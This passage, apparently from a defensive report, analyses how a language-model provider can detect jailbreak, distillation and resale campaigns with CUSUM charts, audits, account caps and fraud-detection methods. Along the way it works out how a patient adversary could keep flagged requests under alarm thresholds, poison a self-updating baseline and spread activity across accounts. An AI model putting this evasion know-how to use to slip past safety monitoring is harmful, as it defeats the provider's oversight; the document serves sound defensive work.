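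The product c·R(c) reaches its maximum of about 0.77 when c is about 3.3. The worst-case damage is therefore about 0.77√γ standard deviations, and the alarm comes after about 23% of γ. A tenfold longer ARL multiplies the worst-case damage by √10, or about 3.2.

For the hypothetical service, with chance variation of 71 flags and one false alarm a year, the worst case is a campaign that adds about 12 flags a day. The table applies the formulas to several campaign sizes.

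| Extra flags a day | Average delay | Extra flags before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 days | 310 |
| 50 | 14 days | 720 |
| 25 | 37 days | 930 |
| 12 | 87 days | 1,040 |
| 5 | 174 days | 870 |
| 1 | 307 days | 310 |

These figures are optimistic for the provider, because each row uses a CUSUM tuned for exactly that campaign. The worst case is about 1,300 flags with a single CUSUM tuned for 50 extra flags, about 2,600 with one tuned for 200, and about 3,400 with the fixed daily limit of 5,197.

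The bound is proportional to the standard deviation, so 5% extra variation raises it from 1,040 flags to about 3,800. It also includes only flagged attempts. 1,040 flags correspond to about 1,150 attempts if the classifier catches 90% of them, but 10,400 if it catches 10%. A provider worried about slow campaigns therefore has more to gain from a better classifier than from a shorter ARL. Still, because the bound grows with the square root of the ARL, cutting a dangerous stream's ARL from 9.6 years to one year reduces the worst case by about two-thirds, which is a reason to divide the false alarm budget unequally.

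In 2026 Ramtin and colleagues extended the theory to observations that arrive in separate steps, such as daily counts. In this setting, the adversary is covert if γ·D stays bounded as γ grows, where D is the evidence per observation. They proved the √γ law for changes in the mean or variance of normally distributed data and in the mean of exponentially distributed data. Their adversary chooses the size of the change at the start and keeps it fixed whatever the chart shows.

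Falsified data can cause the same loss of performance. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) showed that if an attacker controls even one of several sensors feeding a CUSUM, detection delay can grow in proportion to the ARL rather than to its logarithm. A provider that pools counts from partners or regions should therefore also chart each source separately.

### An alarm that looks false

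The bound assumes that the first alarm ends the campaign, but an alarm set off by 12 extra flags a day would be hard to recognise as real. In a sample of 500 flags, reviewers would find about ten correct ones instead of the usual nine, so they would probably record a false alarm and restart the chart. Over a year, the campaign would cause about four such alarms instead of one and add 4,400 flags.

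Charting clusters of similar prompts helps more against adversaries who change slowly than lowering the threshold does, because reviewers would only have to read the dozen or so prompts in one cluster.

Splitting the flags into clusters doesn't change the theoretical maximum a campaign can add before an alarm. Suppose the provider has 2,500 equal clusters and allows one false alarm a year across all of them. Each cluster's standard deviation is a fiftieth of the total's, but its ARL is 2,500 times as long. The maximum scales with the square root of the ARL, so the two changes cancel. The worst case for a campaign in one cluster is still 1,040 flags, but the adversary would need almost 600 years to send them. To last an average of one year before the alarm, it could add only about one flag every three days. Harm per year is therefore a better measure than total harm before an alarm.

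### Limits on an undetected attack

Engineers who protect water plants and power grids have used a similar measure for some time. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and threshold and always stays below that threshold. The detection rate against such an attacker is zero by definition, so it can't be used to compare detectors. The paper instead measures how far an undetected attacker could push the system per unit of time, and plots this against the average time between false alarms.

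A detector without memory judges each reading separately, so an attacker can deviate by the full threshold every time. A CUSUM adds up deviations beyond a small allowance, so the attacker can use up the threshold only once and must then stay within the allowance at each step. Urbina and colleagues tested both on a room-sized water treatment plant, where the attacker falsified a tank's level sensor. A CUSUM with about 170 minutes between false alarms could keep the tank from overflowing. The detector without memory could do so only with a very low threshold, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM also did better on data from a large American water facility and in simulations of a power grid, although most earlier work had used detectors without memory.

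The same argument gives the provider a ceiling that holds for any pattern of attack. If a CUSUM with allowance k and threshold b, both measured in flags above the baseline, raises no alarm for N days, the total excess over those days is at most

b + k·N.

For the CUSUM tuned for 50 extra flags, k is 25 and b is about 370, so if it goes a year without an alarm, the excess over that year is at most 9,500 flags. The maximum is about 36,000 for the chart tuned for 200 and 72,000 for the fixed daily limit. The number of excess flags that came from the campaign is uncertain by about 1,350 either way, because the number of innocent flags varies by chance.

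Jailbreakers would find it hard to get near these ceilings because a user can only add flags to a count that already varies by chance, whereas an attacker who controls a sensor can replace its readings. If a campaign kept the running sum just below the threshold, the next busy day would set off the alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) adds that an attacker must know the exact value of a CUSUM's sum before the attack to stay just under its threshold. The paper treats this as a built-in advantage over detectors without memory.

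### Baseline poisoning

All these limits depend on a baseline that the adversary can't move. Suppose the provider instead moves the baseline 5% of the way towards the latest count each day, and a campaign grows by two flags a day. The campaign's growth widens the gap between the count and the baseline by two flags a day, while the update closes 5% of it. The gap stops growing at 40 flags, because 5% of 40 is two.

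After a year, the campaign adds 730 flags a day and has produced about 133,000, but the daily count is only about 40 above the baseline, which has risen with it. A CUSUM tuned to detect 200 extra flags a day has an allowance of 99, so its sum keeps falling back to zero. With a fixed baseline and only chance variation, the chart tuned for 50 would detect the same campaign in about a month, after roughly 1,000 flags. With 5% extra variation and a chart set to match, detection would take a little under three months, after about 7,000 flags.

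A self-updating baseline can hide steady growth of up to roughly the update weight multiplied by the allowance. Here that is 0.05 × 99, so the daily count can rise by about five flags each day. The chart tuned for 50 lowers this limit to 1.25. Leaving the latest four weeks out of the baseline also helps, because it widens the gap for growth of two flags a day from 40 to 96.

Network security researchers studied this weakness long before language models were in wide use. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examined a detector that learned normal traffic patterns on Abilene, an American research network, from the previous week's data. The detector missed 4% of simulated denial-of-service attacks when the training data were clean. Adding an average of 10% more traffic to the affected links during the training week raised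 the miss rate to 24%. In a slower version called "Boiling Frog", traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, after which the attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

The added traffic worked by making normal behaviour look more variable. A provider therefore needs to protect its estimate of day-to-day variation as much as its estimate of the average. If erratic traffic doubled its estimated standard deviation, the provider would set wider limits, and roughly twice as much could pass before an alarm. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) later tested three poisoning schemes and developed a defence for the same type of detector.

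Some self-updating detectors are harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a neural network that monitored an industrial process and kept learning from new data. It resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in a standard dataset. But measurements in a physical plant have to be consistent with each other, which limits what an attacker can plausibly fake. A daily flag count has no such constraint, so the network detectors are probably the closer comparison.

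### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to compare each month's traffic with a fixed reference period, which a campaign can't shift, using the same frozen classifier for both. The provider still uses its adjustable baseline for daily work. The drawback is that the provider must account for every legitimate change since the reference period, such as growth, new customers and new products. If these estimates are uncertain by 2%, a campaign of 100 flags a day can continue indefinitely, adding 36,500 flags a year. This is far more than the 1,040 in the covert-adversary calculation, which assumes a perfectly known baseline. For most providers, uncertainty about ordinary traffic will matter more than the choice of γ.

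Charts with longer memory help only modestly. Even a CUSUM tuned for the worst case of 12 flags a day would reduce the damage only from about 1,300 flags to 1,040. Its allowance would be six flags, or 0.12% of the daily count, so almost any error in the baseline would set it off. Longer memory is more useful in the baseline. If the baseline were the average of all earlier days, starting with one clean year, then after a year of growth by two flags a day the count would be about 550 flags above the baseline instead of 40. But such a baseline would be almost as slow to follow legitimate growth.

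Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out this trade-off for a detector that flags anything too far from the average of past data. Suppose the average initially comes from n examples, and the attacker wants to move it by x times the distance at which the detector raises an alarm. If the detector keeps a fixed number of examples, the attacker needs

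n·x

new ones. If it keeps its whole history, the attacker needs at least

n·(e^x − 1).

With n at 1,000 and x at 5, the attacker needs 5,000 examples against the fixed window and 147,000 against the full history. But the 20 attacks on web servers in the experiments required an x of only 0.06 to 0.18. Even at 0.18, the attacker needs 180 examples against the fixed window and 197 against the full history, so keeping the full history would have made little difference.

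Limiting the attacker's share of the data worked better, because innocent traffic kept pulling the average back. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic, depending on the attack. When they simulated an attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, an attacker with 14% failed and one with 16% succeeded. If the imaginary service builds its reference set from all its exchanges, 5.5% is 550,000 a day, which few campaigns could supply. If it uses only flagged exchanges, 275 a day would be enough.

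Kloft and Laskov also recommend stopping updates when false alarms become unusually common, since a detector with a poisoned average starts to reject innocent data. Their detector normally rejected 0.1% of innocent requests, and 0.5% was a workable cutoff for stopping updates. But a harmless change in traffic can also freeze the baseline just when it needs updating.

Another simple check is whether the counts fall evenly above and below the baseline. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds such a test to CUSUM, so an attacker can no longer keep every deviation on one side without risking detection. In the example with the self-updating baseline, a gap of 40 flags puts the count above the baseline on about 71% of days. After seven weeks, that is 35 days out of 49, three standard deviations more than expected. But with 5% extra variation, the same evidence takes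 about 20 months to collect, and ordinary growth produces the same pattern.

Sending requests slowly doesn't help an adversary evade random audits. If the provider audits a random 5,000 of its 10 million daily exchanges, then by the rule of three it has a 95% chance of sampling at least one of a campaign's first 6,000 harmful exchanges. This 6,000-exchange limit is the same whether the campaign lasts a week or five years, and it doesn't depend on the baseline, γ or the classifier. But the audit requires reading 5,000 exchanges a day, which would take people 83 hours at a minute each, and halving the limit doubles the work. If a model does the reading, it must be able to recognise harmful answers that the classifier missed.

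Keeping thresholds secret has little downside at first, but it also gives little protection. In the earlier table, an adversary who guesses wrong and adds 50 flags a day instead of 12 still gets 720 flags through, about 70% of the maximum. One who adds five a day gets 84%, although it takes twice as long. Secrecy also makes it harder for customers, regulators and outside researchers to check the monitor. Kloft and Laskov follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if its design is public. A provider can reasonably keep its current settings private, but should calculate its worst case as if the adversary knew them.

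Limiting the number of flags per account forces a slow campaign to use more accounts. Suppose the provider suspends an ordinary account for review at its fifth flag in 30 days. Each account can then contribute four flags a month, so a campaign of 12 flags a day needs about 90 accounts. An innocent user who gets a mistaken flag about every 100 days has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching five in a month. A million such users would have around 16 mistaken suspensions a month, and more if their flags come in bursts. Customers with good reasons for many flags would need higher caps, which would make their accounts more attractive to resellers. Operators with thousands of fraudulent accounts could also keep a campaign running despite the cap, so it works best when accounts are hard to replace.

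### How likely is a patient adversary?

An outsider would struggle to carry out the covert strategy. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker on an ordinary network can observe much the same traffic as the detector. But a language model's user can't see the provider's total number of flags, its forecast or the current value of a CUSUM, and testing the classifier to estimate these values also creates flags.

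Many campaigns have nobody who can slow them down. When thousands of users copy a jailbreak from a forum, none of them gains anything by holding back, and a user who did would barely affect the total. The organisers of a distillation operation or a resale business can control their volume, but they need a lot of it. If the classifier caught everything, Kriminal would have to turn away 94% of its roughly 200 daily messages to stay at 12 flags a day. At the same rate, a laboratory would need more than 200 years to collect a million answers.

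These limits are much weaker for requests that the classifier seldom flags. The operator can then run at high volume right away, and a slower chart won't help the provider. Random audits and tests of the whole traffic are more relevant defences.

Baseline poisoning is more likely than the covert strategy because it can happen without a plan. A jailbreak that spreads by word of mouth may gain two flagged uses a day for months, and a self-updating baseline will absorb them just as it would a deliberate campaign. A provider with limited time should therefore protect its baseline before preparing for an adversary who knows γ.

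### Harms that need only one success

The √γ law measures damage by volume, but a user may want only one correct answer about making a weapon, or one working exploit for a widely used program.

The 2026 paper by Ramtin and colleagues shows that if the damage per day is proportional to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, the largest possible total damage grows like γ^(1−ρ). Damage proportional to the number of extra flags corresponds to ρ = 1/2, which gives the square root. If the first few successes matter most, ρ is smaller. At ρ = 1/4, a tenfold longer ARL multiplies the worst case by 5.6, compared with 3.2 at ρ = 1/2. As ρ approaches zero, the size of the campaign hardly affects the daily damage, and the worst case grows almost in proportion to γ.

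A single request produces no detectable change in rate. One flag is 1.4% of a standard deviation on the imaginary service, and a successful jailbreak may produce no flag. Somebody who tries 35 times before succeeding, as the success rate for prompts from Discord would suggest, adds only half a standard deviation to one day's total. An account-level chart would easily detect 35 flags, but it would miss a user who already has a working method.

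Rate monitoring can still help while an attacker is searching for such a method. The distillation laboratory that began with a trial run of over 12,000 requests could have spread them over a year at 33 a day. If the classifier flagged them all, the CUSUM tuned for 50 a day would raise an alarm after about four weeks and 900 requests. With 5% extra variation and a chart set to match, the alarm would take about five months and 4,900 requests. The laboratory might have found what it needed by then.

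For these harms, the provider has to block the answer itself, even if that means blocking more harmless answers by mistake. If the classifier misses one attempt in ten, someone who makes a single request has a 10% chance of getting past it, whatever threshold the provider has set on its charts.

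## What fraud, intrusion and outbreak monitoring have learned

Phone companies, network operators and public health agencies were looking for rare events in large volumes of data long before language models existed. Several of their detectors were tested on real records, so the results are better evidence than most of what exists for jailbreak detection. But each field also had help that a model provider lacks, such as phone customers who complain about a wrong bill.

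### Phone fraud and a baseline for each customer

In the 1990s, American mobile phones broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted. A thief could intercept the numbers, program them into another phone and make calls at the owner's expense, a crime known as cloning. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) built a detector for cloning from four months of calls in the New York area.

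They first tried to classify single calls, but honest customers sometimes make odd calls, so any classifier that caught a useful share of the cloned accounts also raised far too many false alarms. They therefore judged each account's calls a whole day at a time.

Each account also needed its own baseline. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use each stolen number in the other city. In the pooled records, a call from New York is no more suspicious than one from Los Angeles, but within a single account, the city shows whether the customer or the thief made the call.

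The phone fraud detection system DC-1 searched 879 accounts for patterns that separated the thief's calls from the owner's, such as calls from the Bronx at night. It selected 99 patterns that recurred across accounts, built two monitors from each, and kept the eleven that worked best together. Each monitor first recorded 30 days of fraud-free use. If a customer normally spent five minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes scored 5. DC-1 used a weighted sum of the scores to decide whether to raise an alarm.

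Fawcett and Provost priced a false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and missed fraud at 40 cents a minute. The table shows average results on test sets of 5,000 account-days, 1,000 of which included fraud, with each detector set to minimise cost.

| Detector | Account-days judged correctly | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every account every day | 20% | $20,000 |
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
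| Overlapping calls and impossible journeys | 82% | $17,578 |
| Jump in the account's total usage | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built profiles | 88% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 91% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 and the hand-built profiles | 91% | $5,078 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a company that never raised an alarm would be right 80% of the time and lose almost as much as one that raised an alarm every day. The check for overlapping calls was usually right when it fired, but many days with fraud had no overlapping calls. Checking for a jump in total usage did surprisingly well for about the simplest detector one could build, achieving 88% of DC-1's savings. Fawcett and Provost caution that its false alarms fall on the heaviest users, who are often the best customers, and that $5 doesn't cover the cost of annoying them. Still, a provider should probably chart each account's volume and flags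 before building anything more elaborate.

By the same costs, a missed day of fraud lost about $18 on average, so an alarm was worth raising if the chance of fraud was above roughly 22%. On the imaginary service, only 1.8% of flags are correct. Reading every flag is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attempt does at least 55 times as much harm as a review costs, which is easy to believe for biological weapons but less so for rude fiction.

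When a thief cloned a phone, the thief's calls were added to those of an honest owner who already had a calling history. Misuse of a stolen key to a business's model account closely resembles this case. An account opened to jailbreak a model differs because it has no clean period, so a profile of its first 30 days would record the misuse as normal.

Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, distinguish two kinds of credit card fraud. A thief with a stolen card spends as much as possible before the owner notices. Someone who obtained a card with false details is in no such hurry, and the bank may suspect nothing until the repayments are due. A new card has no spending history, so the bank has to compare it with other customers' cards. First-time cardholders usually start cautiously, so one who makes many purchases straight away deserves a closer look. A language model provider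 can likewise compare a new account with the first weeks of other new accounts.

### Scoring alarms by when they come

DC-1's evaluation treated every account-day separately, although an alarm on the first day of fraud prevents more loss than one on the tenth. *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999) took up the wider problem of noticing interesting changes in behaviour. In a talk with the same title, Provost (2001) lists fraud, network faults, intrusions and news alerts as examples. In this approach, the value of a correct alarm depends on when the activity began and when the alarm came. Several alarms about one event don't have equal value, and the burden of false alarms is measured per unit of time.

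Kriminal ran for at least 95 days before ThreatDown exposed it. An alarm on day 2 would have left 98% of that period in which to act, and an alarm on day 80 only 16%, though both would count as catching the campaign. A provider can score the first alarm by the share of the period remaining and give later alarms about the same campaign no credit.

The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) is a graph that, unlike the more common ROC curve, takes time to detection into account, according to the documentation of Temporian, a software library for time series. Much of the work on account-level misuse measures performance with AUC, but AMOC suits campaign monitoring better because AUC does not account for detection speed.

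### Floods and a ratio that stays constant

A TCP connection starts with a SYN packet and normally ends with a FIN packet, or an RST packet if one side breaks it off. In a SYN flood, an attacker can disable a web server by sending SYN packets with false return addresses until the server's queue is full of connections that are never completed.

The number of opening packets is a poor signal by itself because it varies with the time of day and the packets come in bursts. Every 20 seconds, the detector in Wang, Zhang and Shin's *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* subtracts the number of closing packets from the number of opening packets and divides the difference by the average number of closing packets. The result, X, normally stays near zero on small and large networks and at any time of day, because each ordinary connection adds one packet to each count. A CUSUM on X raises the alarm.

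At a router near the attacker, the alarm threshold was 0.6 and the allowance 0.2, so the sum grew steadily only if the flood exceeded a fifth of the normal number of closing packets. Wang and colleagues added ten-minute floods to traffic recorded at the University of North Carolina. A flood of 100 packets a second set off the alarm within 20 seconds, and one of 50 set it off in about a minute and a half. At 35 packets a second the delay was nearly six minutes, and at 33 the detector missed 30% of the floods. Performance was thus much worse for floods just above the allowance, as it is for a CUSUM on flag counts.

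The detector raised no false alarms on clean recordings from three sites, but those recordings total less than four hours. By the rule of three, this only makes it unlikely that false alarms occur more often than about once every 80 minutes, a rate that would make the detector useless in practice.

The detector's location also matters. Near the victim, the whole flood converges, so a detector there raised an alarm within 20 seconds even for the weakest flood able to disable an unprotected server, which was 500 packets a second. Near the source, each router sees only part of the flood, but an alarm there shows which network the traffic comes from. Wang and colleagues calculated that an attacker who needs 14,000 packets a second could send 35 a second from each of 400 networks, which is at the limit of detection. A language model provider faces much the same trade-off between monitoring all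 traffic and monitoring individual accounts.

A provider has to look for a ratio that happens to be stable, because no internet protocol pairs each jailbreak attempt with a harmless event. One candidate is the ratio of classifier flags to model refusals. Both counts should rise when more people make harmful requests, for instance after a news story. A jailbreak method that defeats the model's safety training but not the classifier would raise flags without raising refusals. This ratio would need testing on real logs, and a new model version could shift it suddenly, whereas the packets that open and close a connection stayed the same for decades.

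### Port scans and the sequential test

Before attacking a network, intruders often try many addresses to find vulnerable machines, which is called a port scan. They don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their connection attempts fail, whereas ordinary visitors usually know which address they want. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) used this difference to build a detector based on Wald's sequential test, from which CUSUM was later developed.

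They assumed that an attempt by an ordinary visitor succeeds 80% of the time and one by a scanner 20% of the time. Each failure is then four times as likely from a scanner, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. The test stops at one of two thresholds:

scanner, if the ratio reaches β/α

ordinary visitor, if it falls to (1 − β)/(1 − α).

α is the acceptable chance of flagging an ordinary visitor, and β is the desired chance of catching a scanner. With α at 1% and β at 99%, the upper threshold is 99. Three failures in a row give a likelihood ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the test needs at least four attempts. For a scanner, the expected number of attempts is 5.4.

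Jung and colleagues replayed a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and compared their test with two widely used intrusion detection systems, Bro and Snort. Bro flagged a visitor after it tried 20 different addresses, and Snort after it tried five within a minute.

| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Scanners caught | Average addresses tried before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
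| Sequential test | 96.3% | 96.0% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 100% | 15.0% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 61.5% | 12.6% | 14.1 |

These figures somewhat overstate the test's accuracy. Nobody knew which visitors were scanners, so the researchers counted a visitor as a suspect if more than 80% of the machines it tried failed to respond. The test measures almost the same property, and the researchers acknowledge that the argument is nearly circular. The scanners that Bro had flagged independently are better evidence. The test caught all of them, after an average of four addresses instead of more than 20.

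The sequential test classifies a visitor as one of two kinds. Once Jung and colleagues' detector had classified a visitor as ordinary, it ignored that visitor's later attempts. A provider could use the sequential test to classify users of new accounts and then switch to CUSUM, which detects changes, because an established account may later be stolen or resold.

A 1% error rate is much too high for a large service, though. It meant about 30 wrongly flagged visitors at the laboratory, but among a million accounts it would mean 10,000. Wrongly flagging only ten of them requires an α of one in 100,000. This thousandfold reduction raises the threshold to 99,000, but in the quickest case it takes only five more observations to reach it, nine failures in a row instead of four.

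A provider could treat a language model's refusal like a failed connection, since most jailbreak attempts fail. But innocent users also rephrase refused requests. Jung and colleagues counted only the first attempt to reach each address, and a provider could similarly count only one refusal for each distinct request.

The difference between innocent and hostile behaviour can also shrink. Alsaleh and van Oorschot note in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that many networks now constantly add and remove machines and services, so more ordinary connections are likely to fail. If ordinary visitors succeeded 60% of the time instead of 80%, the expected number of attempts needed to catch a scanner would rise from 5.4 to about 13. A stricter model that refuses more harmless requests would slow an account-level test in the same way.

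### From a signal to an action

The sequential test found nearly 14,000 hostile addresses in one day at the Berkeley laboratory, while Bro flagged 122 scanners. Most of the 14,000 were probably infected computers. The laboratory used Bro's alarms to block scanners automatically, but its equipment couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day. To use the better detection, it would have needed a way to decide which scanners were worth blocking.

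Nearly all the remaining false alarms came from web crawlers and proxies. A proxy passes on the traffic of many people, some of them hostile, so blocking it blocks all of them. Jung and colleagues suggested requiring stronger evidence before blocking such addresses, or using blocks that expire automatically. A business that offers a chatbot built on another company's model is like a proxy, because its customers' jailbreak attempts count against its account. A malicious customer could send them deliberately to get the business banned. If the business passes on enough information to tell its users apart, limiting the conversation or end user involved is a better first step than suspending the account.

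In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators rarely used the machine-learning anomaly detectors that researchers kept building. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the wide variety of normal traffic and the lack of good data for training and testing. They also described a "semantic gap": an alarm that shows only that something is unusual leaves staff to work out what it means. A port scan alarm leaves a much smaller gap, because staff can see at once that an address tried five machines and none responded. This is a reason for a model provider to prefer alarms based on a rise in one named cluster of prompts over those based on a general measure of strangeness, even if the general measure is slightly more sensitive.

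A provider must also decide whether to act on the first signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the base-rate problem that Axelsson described and calculates how long to wait before responding. The best possible policy was hard to use in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, this policy outperformed common alternatives, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

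Waiting can tell a provider a lot when each account rarely gets a mistaken flag. Suppose an account on the imaginary service has just received its first flag, which has a 1.8% chance of being correct. Innocent users get a mistaken flag about once in 100 days, and users who misuse the model get about one flag a day. A second flag within three days raises the chance of misuse to about 37%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. Repeated versions of one request should again count only once.

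Waiting gives a real attacker three more days of access. That may be acceptable if the attacker is after sexual role-play, but if they want help with weapons, the provider should restrict the account in the meantime.

### Accounts that act in step

Social networks had to find fake accounts that looked harmless individually. Facebook's CopyCatch, which Beutel and colleagues described in 2013, searched for groups of accounts that had liked the same pages at around the same times. A single page in common isn't evidence of coordination, but a large group that likes the same series of pages within the same few hours is unlikely to have formed by chance.

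SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues presented in 2014, extended the idea to other actions, such as uploading photos or logging in from the same internet address. It compared pairs of accounts by the share of their actions that matched in both target and time, then grouped the accounts that matched often. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. The accounts acted together because their operators had limited equipment and had to deliver a set number of likes or messages by a deadline. Distillers and resellers also work with limited pools of accounts, so the method should work better on them than on jailbreaks that people copy from a forum.

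Social media likes can be linked by the item liked, but two prompts from the same jailbreak campaign may have no words in common. The provider has to choose what links them, such as a cluster of similar prompts, a shared payment card or a shared internet address.

Phone companies kept lists of the numbers that fraudsters had called and raised an alarm when a customer's calls matched too many of them. Bolton and Hand report that a fraudster whose account has been cut off often calls the same numbers from another one. Operators of model accounts have similar habits. Kriminal and the Alibaba operation each sent the same text with every request. A provider that closes such an operation can keep its fixed text and search new accounts for it. But a list of known prompts will go out of date faster than a list of phone numbers, because an operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while a fraudster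 who wants to reach the same friends has to dial the same numbers.

Old detectors are worth keeping in use. Bolton and Hand point out that new criminals keep entering the field and repeat old methods because they don't know which ones have been caught before. Jailbreakers are likely to repeat old methods too, because old prompts stay online for years.

### Outbreaks, short histories and few reviewers

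Disease surveillance is the closest match to a chart of daily flags, because its data are also counts that vary with seasons and holidays and sometimes swing for no known reason. Two families of methods show how much a long history of data helps.

Farrington and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, designed their method for weekly laboratory reports on hundreds of organisms in England and Wales. Like its successor, Farrington Flexible, it forecasts each week's count from earlier years. To help a small team decide what to read first, it calculates an exceedance score for each organism:

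(actual count − expected count) / (alarm limit − expected count).

A score of 1 or more is an alarm. A stream with an expected count of 10 flags, a limit of 20 and an actual count of 32 scores 2.2. One with an expected count of 300, a limit of 350 and an actual count of 360 scores 1.2. The first ranks higher even though the second has more extra flags. The method also ignored organisms with fewer than five reports in the last four weeks, which removed alarms caused by two or three cases of something rare. For a provider, that rule could hide two or three correct flags in a category such as nerve agents, where even so few deserve attention.

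Few providers have five years of flags from one classifier. The American Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) was built for places with little historical data. Its simplest method, C1, raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the past seven days. C2 does the same but leaves out the two most recent days, in case an outbreak has already begun.

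C1 would fail on the imaginary service if weekends were 20% quieter. A normal week would have five days with about 5,300 flags and two with about 4,240. The seven counts have a standard deviation of 517, mostly because of the weekend, so the limit would be about 6,550. On a weekday, a campaign would have to add about 1,250 flags to cross it, six times as many as the reseller's campaign added. If the provider first adjusted each count for the day of the week, C1 would be a reasonable stopgap for the first weeks after a new classifier arrives.

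Health agencies have two advantages that a provider should not count on. A laboratory can test whether a patient has measles, while two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Attackers may also learn how a monitoring system works and change their behaviour to evade it, which a virus cannot do. Even so, good methods have not stopped health agencies from getting too many alarms. In Joshi and colleagues' 2025 account of the public health group Delphi, a modern system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and reviewers gave up on them.

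### When nobody reports the loss

Fraud monitoring depends on people noticing that their money is gone. In Fawcett and Provost's study, customers denied making some of the calls on their bills and received credits for them. Those credits became the labels used to train DC-1 to detect fraud.

Even these labels had many faults. The customer and the phone company agreed on a range of dates instead of going through every call, and in a dispute the company usually accepted the wider range, so some of the customer's own calls counted as fraud. Recent fraud was missing because nobody had reported it yet. Fawcett and Provost waited two weeks before collecting the data to reduce that gap. The crediting process also overwrote some fields in the records. As a result, their program found that a cell site number of zero was a very strong sign of fraud, when it actually meant that someone had already issued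 a refund. A provider that trains a detector on banned accounts could make the same mistake if banning an account changes its logs.

Bolton and Hand point out that unnoticed fraud is recorded as legitimate, and the company may never know how much of it there is. A detector trained on those records learns to ignore the cases that earlier detectors missed. If investigators check only the accounts that trigger alarms, the new labels can't correct this.

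Most jailbreaks probably go unnoticed, since users seldom report harmful answers they asked for and any victim is unlikely to know that a language model was involved. A phone company heard from its customers when it missed a fraud, which pushed it to detect more. Complaints to a model provider, however, come mainly from users it has blocked or banned by mistake. A provider that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, and random audits are the main way to counter this.

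Stolen account keys are an exception, because a business whose key is used to run jailbreaks sees the charges and has good reason to report them. The provider can then keep the disputed exchanges as examples of misuse from before anyone was watching for it, as long as it remembers that people who steal keys may want different things from people who open their own accounts.

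## Testing the monitor and acting on an alarm

Before relying on a monitor, a provider can run it on the past year's traffic and count how often it would have raised an alarm. This replay tests the forecast, the classifiers, the clusters and the thresholds together. For each day, the monitor may use only data that existed at the time. If the forecast for March draws on figures from April, or the clusters include a jailbreak that nobody had discovered yet, the results will overstate how well the monitor works.

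The provider should also set its thresholds on one part of the history and test them on another. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds for one group of monitors on separate data instead of the test data, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

One year of history can't confirm that a single chart has an ARL of one year. By the rule of three, even a year with no false alarms only shows that the ARL is probably above four months. Testing all the charts together is easier. With a budget of one false alarm a week, a one-year replay should produce about 52, and fewer than 38 or more than 66 would suggest that the thresholds are wrong. In practice the acceptable range is wider, because one news story can set off many charts at once.

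Some alarms in the replay may come from real campaigns that nobody noticed, so someone has to read the flagged exchanges behind an alarm before counting it as false. That is impossible if the provider has already deleted them. Keeping a small random sample of each day's flagged exchanges for a year would help, without the provider having to keep everyone's conversations.

### Planting campaigns in old traffic

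A replay doesn't show how quickly the monitor detects a campaign, because the provider rarely knows when past campaigns began. To measure the delay, the provider can add artificial campaigns to the old records on random dates. These should include at least one that starts suddenly, one that grows slowly and one whose prompts all fall into a single cluster.

It is best to plant whole exchanges and run the classifier on them, because the number of attempts the classifier misses matters as much as the delay. The table shows possible test results for the imaginary service. The first two rows assume 5% extra variation and a chart set for one false alarm a year, and the last row assumes a separate chart for each cluster.

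| Planted campaign | Average delay | Flags before the alarm | Attempts missed, if the classifier catches 90% | Attempts missed, if it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 extra flags a day from the start | 13 days | 2,600 | 290 | 23,400 |
| Growth of two flags a day | 12 weeks | 7,000 | 780 | 63,000 |
| 20 extra flags a day in one cluster | 1 day | 20 | 2 | 180 |

The model will refuse some of the missed attempts. The provider can estimate how many by sending the missed prompts to the model and counting the harmful answers.

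The average delay also doesn't show how long the slowest detections take. In the first row, about one campaign in ten would run for more than three weeks before the alarm. Planting the same campaign on 100 different dates gives a rough idea of how much the delays vary, although dates in the same month share the same busy and quiet days.

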